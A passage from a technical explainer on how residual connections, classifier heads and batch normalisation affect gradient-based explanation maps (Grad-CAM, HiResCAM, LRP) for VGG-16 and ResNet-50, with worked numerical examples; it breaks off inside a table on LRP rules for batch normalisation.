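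Gradient methods need no special rule for the addition in a skip connection. The gradient map, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all use ordinary derivatives, and the chain rule covers sums. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass only at the ReLUs.

Suppose the skip connection outputs 3 and the residual branch outputs −1, so their sum is 2, and the gradient at the sum is also 2. Both paths receive this gradient, so gradient × input assigns them 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 2 = −2. These scores add up to 4, the same as the score of the sum (2 × 2). LRP passes back relevance instead of a gradient, and copying a relevance of 4 to both paths would double the total, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance at the addition.

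### One product or eight paths

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs. Let J_k be the Jacobian of layer k, and g the gradient of the logit at the output of the last layer. For three plain layers, the chain rule gives

gradient at the input = g J_3 J_2 J_1

In a residual network, let J_k be the Jacobian of the residual branch in block k. An identity skip connection adds the identity matrix I, which leaves a gradient unchanged. Leaving aside the ReLU after the addition, three blocks give

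gradient at the input = g (I + J_3)(I + J_2)(I + J_1)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

g (I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2 J_1 + J_3 J_1 + J_3 J_2 + J_3 J_2 J_1)

Each term is one path back through the network, which takes either the residual branch or the skip connection in every block. In the simplest case each Jacobian is a single number. With g = 1 and branch derivatives of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, the paths contribute:

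| Residual branches on the path | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one | 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| two | −0.2, 0.1, −0.08 | −0.18 |
| three | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| all eight paths | | 1.08 |

A plain network with the same three derivatives has only the longest path, so its gradient is −0.04.

Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 give 65,536. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that a residual network is better understood as a collection of such paths, most much shorter than the full depth, than as one very deep network.

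### Where the clean expansion fails

The original residual block, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and used in ResNet-50, applies a ReLU after the addition. In the backward pass, this ReLU multiplies the gradient by 1 where the sum was positive and by 0 where it was negative. If D_k is this mask for block k, each block contributes D_k (I + J_k) instead of I + J_k. The product for three blocks still has eight terms, but each now contains all three masks, so even the path that uses only skip connections can lose part of the gradient.

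He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the clean form and noted that it is only approximate when a ReLU follows the addition. The approximation is worse the more often the sum is negative. The block's input has already been through a ReLU, so the sum can be negative only where the residual branch subtracts more than the input's value. In a 164-layer network on CIFAR-10, they found that after some training the sums were mostly positive and the ReLU had little effect, but it cut off more of the signal in networks with about 1,000 layers. Their alternative design, which ResNet50V2 uses, moves the ReLU into the residual branch and leaves nothing after the addition.

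The other exception is the projection shortcut, which four ResNet-50 blocks use. In those blocks, the projection's Jacobian replaces I, so no path carries the gradient unchanged through the whole network.

### Deleting layers

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on each other by deleting parts of trained networks and measuring the error without retraining. They used a 15-layer VGG and a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, both trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting the residual branch of a single block had no noticeable effect on the residual network, except in the blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet behaved similarly.

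Deleting a layer from the VGG broke its only path, while deleting one branch from the residual network left half of its paths intact. Deleting more branches raised the error smoothly. With ten of the 54 branches gone, the error was still only around 0.2, although only one path in 1,024 remained.

They then measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of different lengths. For each measurement, they picked some blocks at random, sent the gradient through the residual branch in those blocks, and used the skip connection everywhere else. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of residual branches on the path. From these sizes and the number of paths of each length, they concluded that almost all the gradient comes from paths with 5 to 17 residual branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To favour such short paths, they trained a network with only 23 randomly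 chosen blocks active at a time. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

The calculation adds up the sizes of the path gradients and ignores their signs. In the three-block example, the gradients of the paths with two branches total 0.38 in size, but they partly cancel and sum to −0.18. The result is therefore better evidence of which paths carry a strong signal than of the exact composition of an attribution map.

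The "shallow" paths in a ResNet can still be deeper than VGG-16's only path, which has 13 convolutions. Each block in the 110-layer network has two convolutions, so its dominant paths are 10 to 34 layers deep. In ResNet-50, a path of average length goes through eight residual branches with three convolutions each. With the stem and an average of two projections, it has 27 convolutions, about twice as many as VGG-16.

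### The gradient splits into paths, but the logit does not

The eight-term sum is exact for the gradient because derivatives are linear. The logit does not split this way, because the third branch receives the combined output of everything before it, and the branch contains ReLUs, so its response to a sum differs from the sum of its responses to the separate parts. The terms of the gradient are not independent either, since J_3 depends on which ReLUs are active in block 3, and that depends on blocks 1 and 2.

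In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) derive a series for the output of a residual network whose branches are multiplied by a small constant. The first-order terms are the outputs of the individual branches. The second-order terms contain the derivative of a later branch applied to the output of an earlier one, not the two branches run in sequence. They note that the paths share weights, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble.

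Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested the additive reading on trained ImageNet networks. They ran ResNet-18 with every on/off combination of its eight residual branches, 256 in all. If each combination supplied an independent share of the prediction, adding or averaging the outputs should roughly recover the full network's logits. The average had the same top class as the full network for only 0.6% of 10,000 images. For ResNet-34, which has 65,536 combinations, the top class matched for 2.5% of 1,000 images.

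They also measured interactions, meaning the part of the output that appears only when every branch in a particular set is active. The squared sizes of these interactions, summed separately for each number of branches, peaked at five branches in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. This is partly because there are more possible sets of those sizes, since eight branches form 56 sets of five but only 28 pairs. Even so, the result rules out treating the prediction as a sum of contributions from short, separate networks, so an attribution map for a ResNet can't be read that way either, even if short paths dominate its gradient.

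### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes between inputs, whereas path lengths concern the gradient at a single input. They built networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network fell between these two patterns.

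Gradients for different inputs become less correlated with depth because the inputs activate different ReLUs. The gradient is a sum over paths of active neurons from input to output, and two inputs share only the paths on which every neuron is active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. Under this assumption, half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other, so each layer halves the correlation between the two gradients.

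A skip connection in the model has no ReLU, so it contributes the same amount for both inputs. In each block, the skip connection and the branch contribute equally to the variance of the gradient, giving 1 + 1 = 2. The skip connection also adds 1 to the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs, but the branch adds only ½, giving 1.5. Each block therefore multiplies the correlation between the gradients by 1.5/2 = ¾.

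Batch normalisation slows the decay of the correlation much further. The variance of the activations grows from block to block, but batch normalisation scales each branch's input back to a fixed variance. Later branches therefore add less and less relative to what the skip connection carries, so they reduce the correlation less.

| Network with L layers or blocks | Correlation between gradients | L = 10 | L = 50 |
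|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | 0.06 | 0.0000006 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The constant β scales the output of each residual branch. The table uses β = 1, as in an ordinary ResNet. Smaller values preserve more correlation. For 100 layers, the model predicts a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1.

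These rates apply to fully connected networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues also compared convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. For each network, they measured how closely the input gradients of a batch of images resembled a set of random vectors. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones.

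### What shattering predicts for the maps

If gradients are shattered, the gradient map depends heavily on the exact input. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice can produce a quite different map. Methods that average gradients over many inputs should therefore produce maps that differ greatly from the gradient map for a single input.

SmoothGrad is the clearest case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as a remedy for shattering that in effect replaces the network with a smoothed version of itself. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 noisy copies, with noise of 5% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Suppose that the gradients at any two of n copies have correlation ρ and that their mean over random weights is zero, as in the theory. Averaging then multiplies the typical size of the gradient by

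√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With 50 copies and ρ = 0, the average is about a seventh the size of a single gradient, because the gradients mostly cancel. With ρ = 0.25, it is about half the size. SmoothGrad should therefore change the maps of a plain network with shattered gradients more than those of a ResNet.

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, so it should remove some of the same fluctuation. But it then multiplies the average by the pixel differences between the input and the baseline, which brings the fine detail of the photograph into the map.

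### Why this does not settle VGG-16 against ResNet-50

The theory compares plain and residual networks of equal depth, but VGG and ResNet differ greatly in depth. The assumption about active neurons also fits the original VGG-16 poorly, because that network has no batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the assumption holds on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without it, the share of neurons active for both inputs rises with depth, so the rate of 1/2^L does not apply directly.

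Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, so the gradients of a trained network may be less shattered than these rates suggest. They also showed that the starting weights matter as much as the architecture. When they initialised a modified plain network so that it behaved like a linear one, it trained about as well as a ResNet at depths of almost 200 layers.

Shattering is also different from the speckle that people see in a map. Shattering is a lack of correlation between the gradients at different inputs, while speckle is variation between neighbouring pixels in the map of one input. A linear model with irregular weights has the same speckled gradient map for every image, so it has speckle without shattering. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the two are linked for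 photographs. In their analysis, a network whose output changes sharply with pixel values also has more fine detail in its gradient map. Their proof relies on a simplified model of trained networks, so the link also needs to be measured.

### Gradient noise in trained networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with and without skip connections and batch normalisation, and measured the strength of the high frequencies, or fine detail, in the gradient maps. Skip connections increased the fine detail slightly, and batch normalisation generally increased it a lot. In a separate test, depth made little difference. None of these results matches a simple reading of the shattering theory, and the researchers leave reconciling the two to future research. Both can be true, because the shattering result concerns random weights and different inputs,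 while the new results concern trained weights and neighbouring pixels.

They also computed the average frequency of several kinds of map. Lower values mean smoother maps, and the values are comparable only within a column.

| Map | Plain network on Imagenette | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.390 | 0.263 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.247 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.253 |

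SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by 27% in the plain network and by 6% in ResNet-50, which fits the prediction. Integrated Gradients made the plain network's maps slightly less smooth, which does not fit it. The two networks differ in size and training data as well as in skip connections, so neither result shows the effect of architecture alone. Some of the fine detail in ResNet-50's maps also comes from its strided convolutions.

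Trained residual networks do not have clean gradient maps by default. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a noisy map from a normally trained ResNet-50 next to much sparser maps from ResNet-50s trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead the network.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how adversarial training changes the gradient maps of residual networks with fewer layers than ResNet-50. They scored sparsity from 0, where all pixels have equal scores, to 1, where one pixel has the entire score. Adversarial training raised sparsity from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. It also made the maps more stable when noise was added to the image. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette, so the adversarially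 trained networks had learned different functions from the originals. A difference between the maps of one VGG and one ResNet could therefore come from training alone.

Even if ResNet-50's maps were smoother, they would not necessarily be more faithful. A map with the same broad blob in the middle of every photograph would be smooth but useless. And if a network's output depends on individual pixels, an accurate gradient map has to be grainy. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore measure how far a map has moved from the original network by how much detail a method such as SmoothGrad removes.

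People's preferences are a poor guide to how faithful a gradient map is. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate their trust in gradient maps for images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On a five-point scale, maps from normally trained networks averaged 2.02 and maps from adversarially trained ones 3.08. But the two kinds of map scored almost the same on a faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, where higher scores are better. Normally trained networks scored 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST, while adversarially trained ones scored 0.23 and 0.21.

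## How the classifier head changes Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise in pixel gradients by following the gradient back only to a late convolutional layer. The gradient then passes through little more than the classifier head, the layers that turn the last convolutional activations into logits. Because VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have very different heads, Grad-CAM breaks down the logit exactly on ResNet-50 but only approximately on VGG-16.

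### The formula

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to work on many kinds of convolutional network without retraining. The user picks a class and a target layer. Let f be the logit of that class, A_k(p) the activation of channel k at position p in the target layer, and Z the number of positions.

1. Backpropagation computes the gradient g_k(p) = ∂f/∂A_k(p) for every channel and position.
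2. Averaging over positions gives each channel a single weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p g_k(p).
3. Each position gets the weighted sum of its activations, M(p) = Σ_k α_k A_k(p).
4. A ReLU sets negative values of M to zero, and the software enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

The ReLU makes the map much better at locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region and counted an image as an error if the box or the predicted class was wrong. On ImageNet, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. But the ReLU discards evidence against the class, so only M, the map before the ReLU, can add up to the logit.

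### ResNet-50 has the same gradient at every position

ResNet-50's head averages each channel over the 49 positions of a 7 × 7 grid and applies one linear layer. With w_k for the weight that connects channel k to the class and b for the bias,

f = Σ_k w_k × (1/49) Σ_p A_k(p) + b

A small increase in one activation of channel k raises that channel's mean by 1/49 as much, whichever position it is in. The gradient is therefore w_k/49 at all 49 positions, and step 2 averages 49 equal numbers. The map is

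M(p) = (1/49) Σ_k w_k A_k(p)

Apart from the factor 1/49, which disappears when the software rescales the map for display, this is class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that reads the weights directly from the linear layer. The values of M sum to exactly f − b, so each value is its position's contribution to the logit. The channel weights are the same for every photograph.

This result depends on using the output of the whole last block as the target layer. "The last convolution layer" could also mean the last convolution in the residual branch. That convolution's output doesn't include the skip connection's contribution, and its gradient varies between positions because it is zero wherever the block's final ReLU outputs zero.

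The Grad-CAM map also depends on the software used. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some programs labelled Grad-CAM average only the positive gradients. On ResNet-50, such a program ignores every channel with a negative weight, so its map no longer adds up to the logit.

### VGG-16 has a different gradient at each position

VGG-16's last max-pooling layer outputs 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 25,088 activations. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* shows the head flattening them into one list for a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons. This layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the same feature can count for a class in one part of the image and against it in another. Two more fully connected layers follow, and the ReLUs between the three layers make the gradients also depend on the input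 image.

The code also includes a layer named "avgpool", the name that torchvision's ResNet uses for its global average pooling. In VGG-16, however, the layer always outputs a 7 × 7 grid, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Why average pooling is called in vgg16 forward method?* explains. For a 224 × 224 image, the layer's input is already 7 × 7, so the layer changes nothing.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that CAM and its variants assume activations relate linearly to the logit through global average pooling. ResNet-50 meets that assumption, but VGG-16 does not. Selvaraju and colleagues meant Grad-CAM to cover both kinds of network and describe its channel weights as a "partial linearization" of the layers above the target layer. On VGG-16, this means replacing each channel's 49 different gradients with their mean.

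For example, suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, with activations 3 on the left and 2 on the right. The head is linear with no bias, and the logit's gradients at these positions are −1 and 3, so the logit is −3 + 6 = 3. The mean gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the positions scores of 3 and 2. The left position gets the higher score, even though it lowered the logit and only the right position raised it.

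Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence completely. If the gradients are 2 at the left position and −2 at the right, their mean is zero and the map is blank, even though the left position contributed 6 to the logit and the right contributed −4.

If the gradient is 0 at the left position and 2 at the right, the left position has no effect on the logit but still gets the higher score. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for an input that has no effect. A real VGG-16 adds up 512 channels, so the errors in different channels may partly cancel.

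Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on the ordinary VGG-16 with CAM on a retrained version that uses global average pooling.

| | Grad-CAM, original head | CAM, pooling head |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, top prediction | 56.51% | 57.20% |
| Localisation error, top five predictions | 46.41% | 45.14% |
| Classification error, top prediction | 30.38% | 33.40% |

The localisation errors are close, and they include classification mistakes, which put the retrained network at a disadvantage. Averaging the gradients does not seem to harm bounding-box localisation much.

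### HiResCAM keeps the gradients separate

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map is always a scaled copy of its activations, sometimes with the sign reversed. The gradients may show that the channel matters in only one place, but the average removes that information. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies first and never averages:

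M(p) = Σ_k g_k(p) A_k(p)

HiResCAM is gradient × input with the target layer's activations as the inputs. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights and each product is one term of the logit. The map then sums to the logit minus the bias, f − b, and shows exactly what each position contributed. ResNet-50 is a special case of such a network, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map on its last block.

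To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin therefore had to build networks on which the methods give different results. They modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, another image classifier, to have one fully connected layer and no global average pooling. They tested the methods on images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines drawn around objects of 20 classes.

On the ResNet variant, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the positions' true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class by definition, because Draelos and Carin define the true contributions by the same product that HiResCAM computes.

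Their other tests show how the averaging changes the way a map looks. They showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, with five workers per pair, and asked which highlighted area was bigger. For dogs, the workers chose Grad-CAM 71% of the time and HiResCAM 14%. They also chose Grad-CAM more often for most other classes, but usually chose HiResCAM for potted plants.

Grad-CAM also matched the object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1%. HiResCAM is exact on these networks, so the less accurate map had the higher overlap. Draelos and Carin reject overlap with an object as a test of whether an explanation is correct.

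In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the lungs.

Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not extend to VGG-16, because VGG-16 has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM still avoids averaging the gradients there, but gradients describe the effect of small changes, and removing a position entirely may switch ReLUs on or off. Suppose a head computes ReLU(A(left) − A(right)) with activations 3 and 2. The output is 1, and HiResCAM assigns 3 to the left position and −2 to the right. Setting the left activation to zero lowers the output by only 1, because a ReLU's output cannot be negative.

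### XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

XGrad-CAM, from Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, keeps one weight per channel but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Gradients at strongly activated positions count for more:

α_k = Σ_p g_k(p) A_k(p) / Σ_p A_k(p)

Multiplying XGrad-CAM's weight for a channel by that channel's activations and summing over positions gives the same total as HiResCAM. XGrad-CAM therefore corrects each channel's total contribution, but not how that contribution is distributed across positions.

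*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang et al.) multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. This keeps the location of the supporting evidence and drops the opposing evidence.

For the two positions with activations 3 and 2, the methods give these scores before any final ReLU:

| Gradients | Logit | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
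| 1, 1 | 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 0, 2 | 4 | 3, 2 | 2.4, 1.6 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| −1, 3 | 3 | 3, 2 | 1.8, 1.2 | −3, 6 | 0, 6 |
| 2, −2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 6, −4 | 6, 0 |

Grad-CAM gives the same map in the first three rows because the mean gradient is 1 in each. ResNet-50's head produces equal gradients, as in the first row, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM always agree on its last block. An experiment there therefore cannot show which of the three is best. LayerCAM differs from them because it leaves out the channels with negative weights.

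### The target layer

Selvaraju and colleagues used VGG-16's last convolution layer, which has a 14 × 14 grid. The *Introduction* to pytorch-grad-cam, a popular software library, suggests the last layer of VGG's convolutional part instead. In torchvision this is the final max-pooling layer, which has a 7 × 7 grid. For ResNet-50, the *Introduction* suggests the last residual block, which also has a 7 × 7 grid.

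These layers also differ in their receptive fields. A position's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect its activation, and the filter sizes and strides determine its size. The table gives the receptive field widths for torchvision's versions of the networks, which take images 224 pixels wide.

| Target layer | Grid | Receptive field | Layers between target and logit |
|---|---|---|---|
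| VGG-16, last convolution | 14 × 14 | 196 pixels | max-pooling, three fully connected layers |
| VGG-16, last max-pooling | 7 × 7 | 212 pixels | three fully connected layers |
| ResNet-50, last block with a 14 × 14 grid | 14 × 14 | 267 pixels | three residual blocks, global average pooling, one linear layer |
| ResNet-50, last block | 7 × 7 | 427 pixels | global average pooling, one linear layer |

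Enlarging a 7 × 7 map spreads each score over a patch about 32 pixels wide, but the score can depend on pixels much further away. The top-left position in the 7 × 7 grid can respond to about 30% of the image in VGG-16 and about 91% in ResNet-50. Even an exact CAM map therefore shows which grid positions contributed to the logit, but not which pixels did.

The receptive field sets only the maximum distance the evidence can come from, and the actual distance depends on the trained weights. In ResNet-50, a path that takes the skip connection in every block spans 11 pixels, and only paths through all 16 residual branches reach the full 427.

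A finer grid also has drawbacks. In VGG-16's 14 × 14 layer, the max-pooling that follows passes each channel's gradient back to at most one position in every 2 × 2 square. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, including the zeros, so it can still highlight positions that were not the maximum in their square. HiResCAM assigns those positions zero in that channel, which can make the map patchy.

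Grad-CAM is less reliable at earlier layers of both networks. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps of a cat got steadily worse at earlier layers of VGG-16. They also found that on a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the last set of blocks, where the grid size stays the same, but failed in earlier sets. They saw similar trends in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

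Skip connections may explain why the failure starts where the grid size changes. Within the last set of blocks, the identity skip connections pass the head's uniform gradient back, except where ReLUs block it. Before the projection at the start of the set, the gradient is no longer uniform. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) instead attributes the noisy maps at intermediate layers to shattered gradients, and takes the channel weights from LRP. Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to combine coarse maps from late layers with finer maps from earlier ones.

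The choice of layer alone can therefore create a difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With VGG-16's last convolution and ResNet-50's last block, the VGG map has four times as many positions and can follow an object's outline more closely, whatever the networks have learned. Using the two 7 × 7 layers removes that advantage, but ResNet-50's receptive field is still twice as wide, and only its map is an exact breakdown of the logit. Using the two 14 × 14 layers puts three residual blocks between the target layer and ResNet-50's head, so its gradients are no longer uniform either. Reporting results for more than one pair of layers can at least show whether a comparison's conclusion depends on this choice.

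## Why batch normalisation changes LRP maps, and how it is merged away

Pooling layers, skip connections and classifier heads change explanation maps by affecting the network's gradient. By contrast, folding the batch normalisation layers of a trained VGG or ResNet into the neighbouring convolutions can change the LRP map even though every output and gradient stays the same. In a small example, folding moves all of the relevance from one input to the other.

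### A fixed scale and shift

During training, a batch normalisation layer computes the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images and uses them to bring the channel to mean 0 and variance 1. It then multiplies the channel by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. At test time the layer uses a mean μ and a variance σ² that it stored during training:

y = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

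The small constant ε prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the epsilon rule. All these numbers stay fixed once training ends, so the layer reduces to

y = s z + t, with s = γ / √(σ² + ε) and t = β − s μ

The scale s and the shift t are the same at every position in a channel. Usually γ starts at 1, but it can become negative during training, which makes s negative too.

A convolution with fixed weights can't reproduce a normalisation layer that depends on the current input. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) contrasts batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current input even at test time. The local renormalisation that Binder and colleagues studied also depends on the current image.

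### One function, opposite maps

Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and −1, so z = 2 − 1 = 1. The batch normalisation layer after it has s = −1 and t = 3, and computes y = −(z − 3) = 2. If y is the network's output, LRP starts with a relevance of 2.

The simplest treatment passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged, because each output of the layer depends on only one input. The neuron then has a relevance of 2 to divide between its inputs. Only the first input contributes positively to z, so the z-plus rule gives 2 to the first input and 0 to the second.

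Substituting z into the formula for y merges the two layers into one:

y = −(a_1 − a_2 − 3) = −a_1 + a_2 + 3

The weights are now −1 and 1, and the bias is 3. Only the second input has a positive weight, so the z-plus rule, with the bias left out, assigns a relevance of 0 to the first input and 2 to the second. The gradient is (−1, 1) in both versions.

The merged version is easier to defend here. Setting the first input to zero raises the output from 2 to 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it to 1. Passing relevance straight through the normalisation ignores the sign of s, so it gives all the positive relevance to the first input, which lowers the output.

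A positive scale multiplies every contribution to z by the same positive factor, so z-plus divides the relevance in the same proportions as before. When normalisation comes directly after a convolution and the rule leaves out biases, merging therefore changes the z-plus shares only in channels with a negative scale. If the rule includes biases, the shift also affects the shares.

### The merged weights and biases

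Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for both cases, whichever of the two layers comes first. Below, a_j is an input, w_jk is the weight connecting it to channel k, and b_k is that channel's bias. For a convolution, j runs over all input channels and positions under the filter.

**Convolution, then normalisation.** The two layers together compute

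y_k = s_k ( Σ_j w_jk a_j + b_k ) + t_k

Multiplying out the bracket gives the weight and bias of a single convolution:

w′_jk = s_k w_jk

b′_k = s_k b_k + t_k = β_k + s_k (b_k − μ_k)

ResNet-50 and the version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation both use this order. Merging removes all 53 batch normalisation layers from ResNet-50 and all 13 from VGG-16.

**Normalisation, then convolution.** Here each input has its own scale and shift:

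y_k = Σ_j w_jk ( s_j a_j + t_j ) + b_k

w′_jk = w_jk s_j

b′_k = b_k + Σ_j w_jk t_j

The new bias collects the shifts of all the inputs, each multiplied by its weight.

### Padding

The second order is harder to merge at the edges of the image. Convolutions usually pad their input with a border of zeros so that the filter can also sit over the edge. In the original network, this padding comes after the normalisation, so padded positions add nothing to the output. But the merged bias contains a shift term for every filter position, including those over the padding.

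Suppose one channel has a shift of 0.5 and a 3 × 3 filter whose weights are all 1. In the middle of the image, all nine filter positions lie over real activations, so the shifts add up to 4.5. At a corner, only four positions do, so the shifts should add up to 2. A merged convolution with a single bias of 4.5 would be 2.5 too high at every corner and would not compute the same function.

*Densenet canonizations*, a proposed addition to the LRP software library Zennit, solves this problem by computing a separate bias for each position and adding the resulting array to the convolution's output. The problem does not arise when the normalisation comes after the convolution, because the scale and shift then act on sums that already include the padding.

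### DenseNet and the thresholded ReLU

DenseNet-121 is harder to rewrite than ResNet-50. Each layer in a dense block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the block and starts with its own batch normalisation. A reply in *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision*, a discussion on Zennit's code page, explains that the output of one convolution therefore goes to several batch normalisation layers. Each has its own scales and shifts, so the convolution can't absorb them all.

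Merging into the next convolution doesn't work directly either, because a ReLU stands in between. The order is normalisation, ReLU, convolution. The way round this is to swap the first two operations, which requires a different ReLU. Let θ = −t/s, the input at which the normalisation outputs exactly zero. For a positive scale,

ReLU( s a + t ) = s × max(a, θ) + t

The function max(a, θ) is a thresholded ReLU, which cuts off at θ instead of zero. If the scale s is negative, min(a, θ) replaces max(a, θ). With s = 2 and t = −6, the threshold is 3. An input of 5 gives 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 on both sides of the equation. An input of 1 gives ReLU(−4) = 0 on the left and 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 on the right.

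The normalisation now comes directly before the convolution and can merge with it, using the correction for padding. *Densenet canonizations* uses the same method at the end of the network, where average pooling separates the last ReLU from the linear layer. The pooling causes no difficulty, since averaging before scaling and shifting gives the same result as averaging afterwards.

In the example, the original network switched off an input of 1 and sent 0 to the convolution. After the swap, the network sends 3 instead, and the merged bias cancels the effect. A rule such as z-plus can then assign relevance to an input that the original network switched off, unless the software blocks that relevance during the backward pass.

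### Where the relevance of the shift goes

Merging makes the shift part of an ordinary bias, and LRP has no single agreed way to treat biases. In the example with inputs 2 and 1, the first input contributes −2 to the merged neuron's output, the second contributes 1 and the bias contributes 3. The bias is therefore larger than the total output, which is 2.

One option is to count the bias as an extra input, as Guillemot and colleagues do. Under z-plus, the second input then receives 0.5, a quarter of the relevance, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.5. Over many layers, such losses can make the pixel scores add up to much less than the logit.

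Leaving the bias out of the denominator preserves the total, but gives the second input a relevance of 2 when it added only 1 to the output. A compromise is to divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, which gives them 0.75 and 1.25. The first input then has positive relevance even though it lowered the output. Binder and colleagues treat the constant term similarly in their rule for local renormalisation.

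The bias can also be kept separate. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* divides a multi-sensor network's activations into one part per sensor and keeps the batch normalisation shift out of all of them. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, object more generally that attribution methods usually overlook the bias. For an image classifier, a separate score for the bias would at least show how much of the logit the heatmap leaves unexplained.

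There is some indirect evidence that the constants matter more in networks with batch normalisation. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, blurred gradient × input maps, replacing each score with a local average. On VGG19 this improved how well the maps localised the right photograph in a grid of four, but on VGG19 with batch normalisation there was no systematic improvement. They suggest that batch normalisation centres the activations around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions close to random and leaves the evidence for or against the class in the biases. That account does not quite fit the usual VGG19, where a ReLU removes the negative values before the next convolution. The experiment did not measure the biases, though its result is compatible with large ones.

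### Giving the layer its own rule

The alternative to merging is to leave the batch normalisation in place and choose an LRP rule for it. Such a rule only has to decide how much relevance continues to z and how much stays with the shift. The rule for the convolution then divides z's relevance among the inputs. For the example, with z-plus at the convolution, the choices give:

| Treatment of the normalisation | First input | Second input | Constants |
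|---|---|---|---|
| Pass relevance through unchanged | 2 | 0 | 0 |
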